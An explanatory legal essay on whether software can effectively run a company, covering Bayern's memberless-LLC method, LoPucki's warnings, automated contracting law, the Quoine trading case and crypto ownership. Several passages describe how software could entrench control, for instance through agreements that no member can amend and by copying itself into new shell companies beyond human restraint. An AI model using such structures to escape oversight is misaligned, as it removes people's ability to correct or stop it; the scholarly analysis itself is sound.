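# What an algorithm-controlled company could do in law

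## What does control of a company give to software that has no legal rights of its own?

A company is a legal person, which means it can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, notes that the vast majority of legal systems recognise two sorts of legal person: "natural persons", who have that status simply because they are human, and entities such as corporations, religious bodies and governments, which have it because the law grants it.

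A program cannot own a house, sign a lease or bring a lawsuit, and the law treats it as property. But it can make the decisions for a company that can do all three. In an algorithm-controlled company, software in fact makes the decisions, whether or not people own the company or hold office in it.

People in the United States usually form companies under state law, as either corporations or limited liability companies (LLCs). Shareholders own a corporation, and a board of directors runs it. An LLC's owners are called members, and a private contract, the operating agreement, determines who runs the company and how. The debate about software has centred on LLCs because statutes leave most of an LLC's structure to this agreement, whereas they fix much of a corporation's.

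### Separate personality and limited liability

Separate personality means that a company's property, contracts and lawsuits belong to the company and not to the people behind it. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC becomes "a separate legal entity" when its founders file a certificate with the state, and it stays one until the certificate is cancelled. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, describes this as a convenient abstraction. Bayern (2014) points out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that lawmakers could have invented special procedures for businesses to sue, own things and make contracts. Instead, the law treats businesses, for many purposes, as if they were individuals.

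Lawyers have never agreed on what a company is. Chesterman sets out three theories, in which a company is shorthand for a web of agreements among people, a creation of the state, or something with a reality and interests of its own. A company with no people in it seems very odd under the first theory but not especially odd under the second. But courts rarely decide cases by choosing a theory, as the philosopher John Dewey observed a century ago, so the wording of the statutes matters more.

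Limited liability is a separate rule that determines who pays a company's debts. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* makes an LLC alone responsible for its debts, so nobody owes them merely for being a member or acting as a manager. If an LLC holds $50,000 and owes $400,000, its creditors can normally collect only $50,000.

Members can still be liable for the company's debts if they agree to guarantee them, or if a court "pierces the veil" because someone has used the company for fraud or injustice. People also remain liable for their own wrongs. Bayern thinks that a developer who negligently releases a dangerous system would probably remain liable even after putting it inside an LLC. Chesterman worries that engineers could build autonomy into a system, disclaim control of it, and leave injured people with a claim against an entity that owns nothing.

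### What a company can do, and who decides that it does it

Capacity is what the law allows an entity to do in its own name. Control is the power to decide that it does so. Company statutes deal with capacity in a "powers clause", and the one in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* is typical. Every Delaware corporation has these powers, among others, whether or not its founding certificate mentions them:

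- to "sue and be sued in all courts" in its corporate name;
- to buy, own, lease, mortgage and sell property of any kind, "wherever situated";
- to appoint officers and agents and pay them;
- to make contracts, borrow money and incur liabilities;
- to set up or manage other corporations;
- to hold shares in other companies and vote them.

Other states reach the same result with a general formula. Vermont's version of the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states have adopted, gives a corporation "the same powers as an individual" to do whatever its business requires (*Vermont Business Corporations*, Vermont Statutes Online). Delaware's LLC statute is just as broad and lets an LLC pursue any lawful business except banking, whether or not for profit.

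The limits on a company's capacity concern the kind of business it does, and they apply whoever is in charge. A Delaware corporation, for instance, cannot take deposits, and it cannot award academic degrees without state approval. But a company that buys a warehouse owns it whether its managers thought hard about the purchase, followed a consultant's spreadsheet or tossed a coin.

Under the older doctrine of *ultra vires* (Latin for "beyond the powers"), a court could treat an act outside a company's stated purposes as void. Even gifts to charity once violated the doctrine, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 122* recounts. It rarely matters now, because companies no longer need narrow purposes and an act that exceeds a corporation's powers is usually still valid. In Vermont, for example, a corporation may engage in "any lawful business" unless its articles restrict it. Delaware lets a lack of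 power be raised in only three kinds of proceeding: a stockholder's suit to stop the act, the corporation's own claim against the officer or director responsible, and an action by the state's attorney general. A supplier who regrets a deal with a software-run corporation therefore cannot escape it by arguing that the corporation lacked the power to make it. If the corporation also has no independent stockholders and no human officers, the attorney general is the only realistic challenger.

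The statutes do assume that a person controls the company. Corporation statutes generally call for a board of human directors, though *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) interprets Delaware's requirement as a default that a corporation's certificate can override. An LLC needs no board, but the Delaware Code defines a manager as a "person", and its list of persons includes human beings, partnerships, trusts, governments and companies but does not mention software. A program therefore cannot simply be named manager. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a Delaware draft bill that would create a new kind of company with an AI agent in that role. Bayern's argument does not require software to hold the title of manager.

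### Bayern's argument

Bayern published the argument in 2014 and developed it through a series of articles and a 2021 book, which the American Law Institute's page on *Autonomous Organizations* presents as a way to give software "functional legal personhood" under existing laws. The fullest statement of the method is in Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*. It has four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
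2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company will act as a given software system determines, within whatever terms the agreement sets.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machines that the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, concedes that autonomous systems are not legal persons. But an agreement, like an algorithm, is a set of rules that turns circumstances into required actions, and the law enforces agreements. People already sign contracts in which the sum due depends on a formula that only a computer calculates, and the result binds them even if nobody follows the calculation. Bayern extends the formula to cover everything the company does. The only technical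 condition is that a court must be able to verify what the software's output was. The software can be as simple as an automated escrow service.

Suppose the program outputs an instruction to buy a house for $350,000. That output has no legal effect on its own, because the program cannot own a house. But the LLC can, and its operating agreement requires it to follow the program's output. In Delaware, the agreement binds the company, its members and its managers, whether or not they have signed it. The LLC therefore buys the house, through any human agents it needs to hire, and takes title in its own name.

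The program can use the company's rights for as long as it keeps control, but it still has no rights of its own. The company owns the house and, after step 3, the program too. If someone lawfully replaced the program, the company would still own the house and the old program would have no claim to it.

Bayern claims only a "thin" personhood, meaning the ability to perform basic legal functions such as contracting, owning and suing. He treats constitutional rights as a separate matter. The idea is not limited to the United States. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), which Bayern co-wrote, covers English, German and Swiss variants.

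Some scholars doubt even the thin version. Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern answers that courts enforce far vaguer agreements, and that drafters can make such contracts as precise as they like. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues that an AI must be capable of being a legal person before it can manage a company. That fits Delaware's definition of a manager, but it is a weaker objection to Bayern, whose argument requires only that the software determine the company's acts, not that it hold an office.

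Step 4 is the contested step because it depends on the claim that an LLC can lawfully continue with no members. The first three steps do not depend on that claim.

### Would courts refuse?

Matthew Scherer has been the most persistent critic of the argument, first in a series of blog posts and then in a 2019 article in the *Nevada Law Journal*. Some of his objections concern statutory definitions. Bayern paraphrases the underlying objection as the thought that the technique is too crazy for courts to tolerate. On this view, legislators wrote the statutes for businesses with people behind them, and a judge would reject the result as absurd even if the statutes literally permit it.

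Bayern asked in a 2019 reply how the question would ever reach a judge. Nobody has to announce that a program runs an LLC, and operating agreements are private, so the company will have been doing business for a while before anyone objects. Suppose it has owned the $350,000 house for eight months, the house is now worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a program makes the company's decisions. It is unclear what the neighbours have lost, or why a former owner who sued should get the house back and keep the money as well. Even if a court dissolved the company, it would continue to exist, and could still sue, while someone wound up its affairs.

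He adds that courts could not draw the line clearly. Software already accepts online orders and schedules pay rises without a human deciding each time. Lawyers once regarded single-owner companies as a dubious loophole, but they are now routine. Only one state has to allow the technique for it to work, because under the "internal affairs" doctrine other states apply the law of the chartering state to a company's governance.

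This is a convincing answer to private plaintiffs. A seller who got the full price has no obvious injury, and courts dislike undoing finished deals. The argument is weaker against the state, and Bayern accepts that officials could still regulate such a company or seek to dissolve it. The point about privacy shows that the arrangement is hard to detect, not that it is lawful. Bayern also says he would not defend a literal reading of the statutes if it led to bad results, so the outcome depends largely on whether judges come to see software-run companies as harmful. His essay cites no court decision about such a company, and both men were making predictions.

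### LoPucki's list

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepts much of Bayern's mechanism but is alarmed by it, and argues that algorithm-controlled companies are harmful. LoPucki doubts that an LLC can last without members, but agrees that a founder could get the same result by having two LLCs become each other's only member and then leaving both.

In LoPucki's account, the practical benefit of a company is that it gives a program an identity that others recognise. A program could already extort a ransom in bitcoin without one, but it would need one to lease premises, open a bank account, sue a customer who failed to pay, or deal with a legitimate supplier. If it used a false human identity, it would always risk exposure. A company's identity is genuine, and businesses are used to dealing with companies whose representatives change.

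From this LoPucki draws a list of rights that an algorithm-controlled company would have:

- privacy;
- owning property;
- entering into contracts;
- representation by counsel;
- freedom from unreasonable search and seizure;
- equal protection of the laws;
- freedom of speech;
- spending money on political campaigns.

LoPucki argues that these rights become "effectively rights of the algorithm". That claim needs to be tested, and the rights have different legal sources. The rights to own property and make contracts come directly from the powers clauses, which apply regardless of who makes the company's decisions. The protections for privacy, equal treatment and political spending come from Supreme Court decisions, and LoPucki cites cases from *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) to *Citizens United* (2010). People ran the companies in those cases. Bayern deliberately does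 not address whether the protections depended on that, while LoPucki, by including them, assumes they did not.

### Owners who delegate, officers who only sign, and nobody at all

How much control the software really has depends on which people remain and what they can still do.

In the mildest arrangement, human owners let software run the business. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new legal form for this, the "A-corp", in *How to Count AIs*. They describe it in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, as "owned by humans, run by AIs". An ordinary LLC can already come close. Even if the owners don't look at a single decision for months, they can take the profits, and they can end the software's control whenever they like by rewriting the operating agreement or switching the software off.

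In other companies, people hold the offices and sign the papers but decide nothing. This meets the formal requirements and gives a bank or a landlord a human being to deal with. Whether these people could step in depends on how the operating agreement is written. A sole member normally can, by amending the agreement, which is why Bayern calls that arrangement fragile. But Delaware lets an operating agreement deny members any vote and restrict how anyone may amend it. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 scattered members, each paid a nominal sum to join. Its agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change, and 20 have taken a further payment to vote no every time. The other 980 are too few to approve a change, so in practice no member can overrule the software.

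*What Can Autonomous Corporations Teach Us About Legal Personhood?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) distinguishes companies with no humans inside them, or "Autonomous Entities", from more conventional corporations. On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for companies run entirely by AI agents. In these companies, human shareholders "may participate, but are not required", according to President Javier Milei, quoted in *Is Argentina's AI Corporation Law Terrifying or an Opportunity for Extreme Good?* (Stevens, 2026).

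Bayern thinks that removing the last human changes little, since software with one willing human collaborator can already do nearly everything that a company can do. That seems right about legal capacity, because a company gains no new powers when its last member leaves. LoPucki replies that removing the human removes a restraint. A human controller has scruples and can go to prison, whereas a program can be copied and the copy given a new company, in some places within an hour and for as little as seventy dollars. The thousand powerless members are a problem for both arguments. They have scruples and could go to prison, but threatening them would achieve nothing, because they cannot change what the company does.

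## Can it make binding contracts when no human has read them?

In the United States it usually can. Around 2000, legislators wrote statutes for online shops and automated stock ordering that allow a contract to bind a company even if software on both sides did all the dealing. It is less clear which legal rule makes the software's act the company's act, and what a court should do when the software agrees to something absurd.

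### Offers and acceptances without a human

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance. Courts judge both mainly by how they would look to a reasonable person on the other side, not by what anyone privately thought, so people could make contracts through machines long before computers existed. In 1971 the English judge Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting the money in. The Singapore Court of Appeal extended this reasoning to trading software in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute about cryptocurrency trades. It also relied on a 2007 English case in which software issued insurance policies that bound the insurers even while the insurers were unaware of them.

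Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's guide. Under the Act's section 14, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent is a program, or some other automated means, that acts without a person reviewing each step. Despite the name, the drafters classed it as a tool. A program can also contract with a person, such as a customer who clicks a button knowing that the click will complete the sale.

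The drafters wanted to defeat the argument that no contract exists because no human intended one. In their official commentary, they wrote that the intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. That reasoning works well for a bookshop whose owner installed the ordering software, but less well for a company whose founder left years ago and whose software has since rewritten itself. The drafters foresaw programs that could learn and change their own instructions, but left the courts to adapt the definition.

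Under UETA, a message counts as received once it reaches the system that the company uses for such messages, even if no individual knows it is there. A supplier's notice of default therefore takes effect even if no human ever opens the inbox. UETA also protects human customers who make mistakes when dealing with a program. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 can avoid the effect of the error if the program gave no chance to correct it, provided that the customer reports it promptly, deals properly with any goods that arrive and has not benefited from them. The company has no matching right, because the rule covers only errors by individuals. If its own software makes the error, the company has to rely on the general law of mistake.

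UETA does not cover wills, and cheques and bank transfers follow their own rules. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from their conduct. Ordinary contract law still decides whether a deal is binding. An exchange of emails for 100 widgets at $1,000 can satisfy a requirement for a signed writing, but the same exchange without a quantity fails, just as a pair of letters would.

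Federal law adds a condition. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (the E-SIGN Act), a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The U.S. Code defines "person" to include corporations and limited liability companies, so the person bound can be the company itself, and the Act does not require a human behind it. But section 7001(h), which contains the condition, does not define when an action is attributable, so the test for that has to come from elsewhere.

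A more recent template supplies one. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, for national legislatures to enact if they wish, and UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide. It covers software that always gives the same output for the same input (deterministic software) and software that does not. Article 5 protects a contract from challenge on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed it. Article 7 deals with attribution in this order:

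1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the software's actions, that procedure applies between them.
2. If they have not, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. An unexpected result is not enough on its own to defeat attribution.

Under the guide, a court would identify the user by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefits from the action, the contract's purpose and trade custom. The user need not know about the individual operations. An algorithm-controlled company that owns its software, pays for the computing and keeps the revenue looks like the user on nearly all of these factors. They could instead point to a founder who claims to have left but still adjusts the settings and takes the profits.

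### Why the software is not the company's agent

Companies have always had to act through somebody, and agency law normally determines when that person's acts bind the company. Suppose a purchasing manager orders $40,000 of steel. The company is bound if the manager had *actual authority*, meaning the manager reasonably believed, from what the company had said or done, that it wanted the order placed. If the company had privately told the manager to spend no more than $10,000, it may still be bound through *apparent authority*. This applies if the steel supplier reasonably believed that the manager could place the order, and the belief came from the company's own words or conduct, such as the job title it gave the manager.

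Neither idea applies directly to a program. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006 and that courts often follow, treats only persons as possible agents. Its commentary classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program's malfunction has the same legal consequences for its user as any other instrument's. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and the law does not treat an instrument as having beliefs. Apparent authority depends on what the supplier believes, but the supplier must believe that a person is acting for the company, and the Restatement does not treat a program as a person.

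So if a program with a $10,000 limit in its settings orders $40,000 of steel, the company's equipment has malfunctioned. The program has not exceeded its authority, because it had none. Usually the result is the same as with the manager, since a supplier who didn't know about the limit can hold the company to what looked like a normal order. But if the supplier did know about the limit, the company can't argue that the program lacked authority, as it could with the manager. It has to argue instead that the order was a mistake and that the supplier knew it was.

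Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility in the opposite way, by arguing that its chatbot was independent enough to be responsible for its own statements. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers, and it replied that passengers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow that for completed travel. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

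The tribunal decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone relied on, and not on whether a contract existed. Its decisions also do not bind other courts. Still, a court seems unlikely to be more lenient with an algorithm-controlled company that tried the same defence. Air Canada at least had human staff whose policy the chatbot had got wrong, while a company with no staff may never have made any statement except through its software.

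Blycha and colleagues also mention *Mobley v Workday* (2024), in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, Workday, not its software. This distinction helps an algorithm-controlled company, because the Restatement allows a company but not a program to be an agent, and its definition does not depend on who makes the company's decisions.

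### Connecting the software to the company

The simplest way round the problem is to treat the software as the company's tool, as the Restatement does. This needs no new law and fits both UETA and the Model Law, whose guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". It also gives outsiders the most protection, because the company is responsible for whatever the software does.

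The weakness of treating the software as a tool is that a tool needs a user. In an ordinary business, directors or owners chose the ordering software and could switch it off, so it is natural to say that the company uses it. If a company has no people, the software decides everything, including which software the company runs. Saying that the company "uses" the software then seems to assume the answer.

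Bayern's operating agreement fills this gap by adopting the software's actions as the company's own. The company then uses the software because a human founder bound it to do so. The agreement also seems to satisfy the E-SIGN Act, since it supplies the legal attribution that the Act requires but does not define.

The agreement is private, though, and a supplier has probably never seen it. It determines which of the program's acts the company has authorised, but under contract law the company may also be bound by an unauthorised act if the supplier reasonably believed it was authorised. If the agreement forbids purchases over $10,000 and the program orders $40,000 of steel through the company's usual ordering system, a court would probably protect a supplier who didn't know about the restriction.

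Some lawyers doubt that the founder's general instruction shows enough intention to support a contract. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, accepts that people who trade through deterministic software intend the resulting contracts even if they do not know the terms at the time. The firm asks whether that still holds when an AI sets the terms by its own judgement, and quotes Lauren Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm cannot show the intention that a promise requires. "Run a profitable storage business" is vague, but the supplier relies on the order, which can state a definite quantity and price. The objection seems stronger where the supplier knows it is dealing with an experimental system and has reason to doubt that the company wants what the system has ordered.

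A legislature could also declare the software to be the company's agent, as Delaware's draft bill would for the AI managers of its new kind of company. The A-corp proposal would use a digital certificate to show outsiders which company an AI acts for. If the software were an agent, the rules on authority would apply, and a company could set spending limits that bind anyone who knows of them. A human agent who claims authority they don't have can be personally liable to the supplier, but that remedy would not work against a program, which has no money of its own.

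The company can appoint a human being or another company to sign for it without any new statute. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* says that such an entity could be a principal. If the software's output, adopted through the operating agreement, is an instruction to a freelance bookkeeper to sign a lease, the bookkeeper has actual authority in the usual sense, and the landlord gets a human signature. The bookkeeper doesn't need to have any say in the decision, or even to read the lease.

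Blycha and colleagues point out that the technical standards AI agents now use to identify themselves can show that an agent exists and has permission to access a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or under what legal authority it acts. This is more a practical problem for the other party than a threat to the contract's validity. A supplier may be entitled to payment from the company behind the program without knowing which company that is. The supplier has to prove the connection, though UETA lets it do so in any way it can, including with evidence from security procedures.

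### *Quoine*: whose knowledge counts in a mistake?

Once the company is bound, a party who wants to get out of the contract usually has to argue mistake. The law of mistake is about what people believed and knew, so it is much harder to apply to software than the law of offer and acceptance is.

The facts of *Quoine* show the difficulty. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also did about 98% of the market-making on it, constantly posting offers to buy and sell so that others could trade. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that posted these offers. The program stopped producing new offers to trade between ether and bitcoin, and over six days the existing ones ran out. The exchange's software then wrongly classed two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

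The best price available came from B2C2, another trader, which had programmed its software to quote 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data to calculate a price. That was roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. In 13 trades at 10 or 9.99999 bitcoin, B2C2's software sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate it would have received about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

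In Singapore a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal doubted that there was a relevant mistake. Both sides' programs had worked as designed, and the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail, which is not a mistake about the terms of a trade.

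The judges also considered whose knowledge would have mattered. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. Since the software was deterministic, the majority looked at what its programmer, a director named Maxime Boonen, knew from the time of programming until the contracts formed. The test was whether he wrote the program with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken party would ever accept such an offer, and was acting to take advantage of the mistake. Constructive knowledge means what a reasonable person in his position would have known.

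Boonen passed this test. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and he had thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price. He learned of the fault at Quoine only after the trades. Quoine therefore had no right to cancel them. The result could have been different if he had learned of the fault earlier and left the software running to profit from it, which is why the majority extended the period for assessing his knowledge up to the moment of contract.

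One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was easy here, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". In his view, computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and people who use them do not accept the risk of every obvious malfunction. The majority considered this approach "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms and a court should not act as if they had taken one.

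The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, which matters in a market where software may resell a purchase within seconds. But it works only if there is a programmer, and the majority adopted it for deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". UNCITRAL considered a general rule on state of mind that would have taken into account how a system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. It dropped the idea and left the matter to judges.

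Parties can avoid some of this by agreeing in advance what happens to trades made at absurd prices. Quoine tried to do this with a risk statement on its website, which said that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". But the courts held that the statement was not part of its contract with B2C2, whose terms described completed orders as irreversible. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a European Law Institute project to draft standard terms for automated contracts. The Institute has not yet approved them.

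### An $800 pump for $8

Suppose an algorithm-controlled company sells water pumps for $800 each. Its pricing program receives the supplier's price in cents, divides it by 100 and adds 25%, so 64,000 cents becomes $640 and then $800. One night the supplier starts sending prices in dollars. The program divides 640 by 100, adds 25% and offers the pumps at $8. By morning a plumbing wholesaler has ordered 500 of them for $4,000, which at the usual price would have cost $400,000.

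In the first version of this case, a human programmer wrote the pricing rule and still maintains it. American courts generally follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which defines a mistake as a belief that does not match the facts. The company can cancel the contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption, the effect on it was serious, it had not taken on the risk of the mistake, and the buyer had reason to know of it. The programmer can testify to having believed that the prices would arrive in cents, and the code supports this. A wholesaler who sees pumps at a hundredth of their normal price has every reason to suspect an error. The wholesaler could reply that anyone who lets software set prices unchecked takes the risk, but that argument is weak from a buyer who must have noticed the error, so the company can probably keep its pumps.

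The case is harder if the wholesaler's software placed the order and no human there saw the price. Under the *Quoine* majority's approach, a court would look at the state of mind of the wholesaler's programmer. A program written to buy any suitable pump under $700 has an innocent purpose, but one written to find prices below 5% of the market rate and order before the seller can notice looks like a device for exploiting errors.

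Now remove the company's programmer. The founder has left, the software has since written its own pricing rule, and no human being has ever seen that rule. The wholesaler still has reason to suspect an error, but the company has to show that it was mistaken, and there may be nobody whose belief was false. A court could deal with this in several ways:

- **It could find no mistake.** The operating agreement commits the company to whatever the software determines, and the software determined $8. The company has to deliver, and loses $396,000. If it has no owners, its creditors may end up bearing much of the loss.
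- **It could use the founder's beliefs.** But the founder never considered this rule, and may have known nothing about pumps.
- **It could use the software's records.** If they show that the program valued the pumps at $800 and was aiming for a 25% margin, the court could treat that as the company's belief. It would then have to accept that data in a program can count as a company's state of mind, a question that also arises in tort and criminal law.
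- **It could apply an objective test.** Mance's reasonable trader would see at once that $8 was an error, whoever or whatever had set the price.

The Model Law contains an optional rule of the last kind. Under article 8, the wholesaler cannot rely on the $8 offer if the company could not reasonably have expected its software to make it, and the wholesaler knew or should have known that the company did not expect it. According to the guide, an action is unexpected if the party would have refused the deal, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, if it had known. An objective test is the most convincing of the four because it is easy enough to apply to a business that sells pumps, even if no human works there, and it does not require a court to decide whether software has beliefs.

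The choice matters even more when the company is the one that gains. Suppose a human seller mistypes $800 as $8, and the algorithm-controlled company's software buys all 500 pumps. The *Quoine* majority would look for a programmer, or someone running the program, who knew about such mistakes and meant to profit from them. The judges adopted that test partly because two academic commentators had warned that automated traders might otherwise become immune from the law of mistake. But if nobody wrote the rule and nobody is running the program, the company would have that immunity. It would keep $400,000 worth of pumps for $4,000, while a human buyer who had noticed the mistake would have to give them back.

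## What can it own, and can it hold money?

However they were priced, the 500 pumps belong to the company once the sale is complete. It has title to them, meaning legal ownership, in its own name. An American company can hold title to almost anything that a person can own:

- land and buildings, which county records list under the company's name;
- goods, from pumps to computers;
- shares in other companies;
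- debts that others owe it, so a customer's unpaid $12,000 bill is an asset that the company can sell or pledge to a lender;
- patents, copyrights and trademarks.

Because the title is the company's, a member who sells its van and keeps the money has sold someone else's van.

Software can buy land for the company more easily than it can sell it, because usually only the seller signs the deed. When the company sells, recording offices generally require a notary's certificate that a human being appeared and acknowledged the signature. The freelance bookkeeper who signs the company's leases could also sign the deed and appear before the notary.

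A few laws bar companies from owning certain property, or allow it only if particular people own or control the company. Iowa generally bars corporations and LLCs from acquiring farmland, with exceptions such as one for companies controlled by a farming family. A company with no members would not qualify for that exception. States license only humans to practise medicine, and California requires licensed doctors to own at least 51% of a medical corporation. An algorithm-controlled company could own a California clinic's building and scanners, but not the medical practice.

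### Whose creditors can take the property?

People can own things together without forming a company, so legal scholars have asked what a company adds. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argue that a business needs someone with authority to commit it to contracts, and a pool of assets that makes its promises credible. A company's pool is separate from the property of its owners and managers. Hansmann and Kraakman call this separation asset partitioning, and *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* describes their account as the dominant theory among business-law scholars.

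The partition protects the owners' property from the company's creditors, through limited liability, and the company's property from the owners' creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman consider the second protection more important because businesses could not practicably create it by contract alone.

Suppose a software-run LLC owns a $350,000 house and owes a roofer $30,000, while one of its members personally owes a credit-card company $100,000. The roofer has first claim on the house. The card company cannot take the house, and at most it can take over the member's right to payments from the LLC.

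How much this protects the software depends on what the member's position is worth. A creditor who takes over from a sole member may gain enough power to close the company and sell the house, though American courts have disagreed about when to allow that. A creditor who takes over from one of Bayern's 1,000 scattered members gets a single useless vote. An LLC with no members has no owners whose creditors could make a claim. It most closely resembles nonprofit corporations and charitable trusts, where Hansmann and Kraakman find the strongest partition. If a beneficiary of a charitable trust goes bankrupt, the beneficiary's creditors cannot claim even the future benefits.

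The company's own creditors can still take everything it has, but they may have nothing else to rely on. Hansmann and Kraakman mention that the fear of prison or disgrace can make managers and owners keep a firm's promises, though they think this fear is a poor substitute for assets. A company without people has no one to fear either, so a careful supplier would ask it for a deposit or for security over its property.

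A company can last indefinitely, which matters for a similar reason. Human fortunes break up when people die, divorce or spend the money. Suppose a company starts with $500,000 and earns 5% a year after tax. After 50 years, it still has $500,000 if its owner withdraws the profit every year, but about $5.7 million if nobody withdraws anything. After a century without withdrawals, it has about $66 million.

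Few businesses grow steadily for that long, and an ownerless one doesn't have to try. Bayern suggests a network of vending machines with no owner might charge lower prices because it would not need to make a profit. Demand for ownerless companies may also be low. Häusermann, in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, expects more demand for software-run companies that pay human owners, who will then want a say in them. But a single founder with unusual motives is enough to start an ownerless company, and after that no heir or owner's creditor can break it up.

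### Bank accounts, payment companies and cryptocurrency

Money in a bank account is a debt. When a company deposits $50,000, the bank owns the cash and owes the company $50,000 under a contract. Software can send the payment instructions, but the bank's contract must be with someone the law recognises. Before opening the account, an American bank must verify who the customer is and, for most companies, identify a human who controls it. Many countries also collect this information in ownership registers.

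Bayern points out that the law could be different on this point. A bank could in principle treat whoever knows an account's passcode as its owner, and then a program could be a customer.

A balance with a payment company such as PayPal is also a customer's claim against a business. The company keeps the records and can refuse a transaction or freeze the account. If it fails, what the customer can recover depends on the company's terms and on how it held the money.

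Bitcoin has no such business in the middle. Thousands of computers keep a shared record of who can spend which coins, and the network accepts a payment if it carries the right digital signature. Making that signature requires a private key, which is a secret number. The network does not check whether a person, a company or a program used the key. (Some other tokens, including the main dollar-backed stablecoins, have an issuer that can freeze them, so they are closer to a PayPal balance.)

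Bayern's 2014 essay begins by imagining a program that stores backup copies of people's files, charges them in bitcoin and spends the bitcoin on its own storage and computing. It could also pay people to refill vending machines. The program has no bank, no owner and no company, and Bayern thought building it would be a fairly minor engineering problem. It would be rich in practical terms but would legally own nothing.

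### What ownership adds to a key

The difference shows when someone steals the money. In the English High Court's *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor*, decided in March 2026, nobody disputed that the claimant owned about 2,323 bitcoin. He kept the key on a PIN-protected device, but anyone who learned his "seed phrase", a list of 24 random words, could recreate the wallet without the device. According to CMS's *Victims of cryptocurrency theft cannot pursue claims in conversion*, he alleges that his estranged wife secretly recorded him to get the phrase and took coins worth at least £160 million.

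Anyone with the phrase could move the coins, but the claimant could go to court because he owned them. The court did reject his claim for conversion, the tort of wrongfully dealing with someone else's goods, because it does not cover bitcoin in English law. Victims usually rely instead on claims that require a defendant to give up property or a benefit that belongs to someone else.

All of these claims assume that a cryptocurrency can be property. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things someone can physically possess, and rights, such as debts, that someone can enforce only through a legal claim. Crypto-tokens fit neither category, which left doubt about whether they could be property. The UK's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* removed that doubt by providing that a digital thing can be property even if it belongs to neither category.

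In the United States, many states have added Article 12 to the Uniform Commercial Code, their shared template for commercial law. Morgan Lewis' *New York Adopts 2022 UCC Amendments* (2026) reports that New York's version took effect on 3 June 2026. Article 12 attaches legal consequences to control of a digital asset, but it leaves most questions of ownership to other law. For instance, IICLE's *Corporate and Commercial Flashpoints June 2025* (2025) explains that when someone sells bitcoin, ordinary property law determines whether the seller had the right to sell it.

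Article 12 also limits what an owner can recover. *UCC Articles 9 and 12*, by Citron, Caporale and Podolnyy, describes a "qualifying purchaser" as someone who pays for the asset in good faith, obtains control of it and has no notice of competing claims. That buyer keeps the asset even if the seller stole it.

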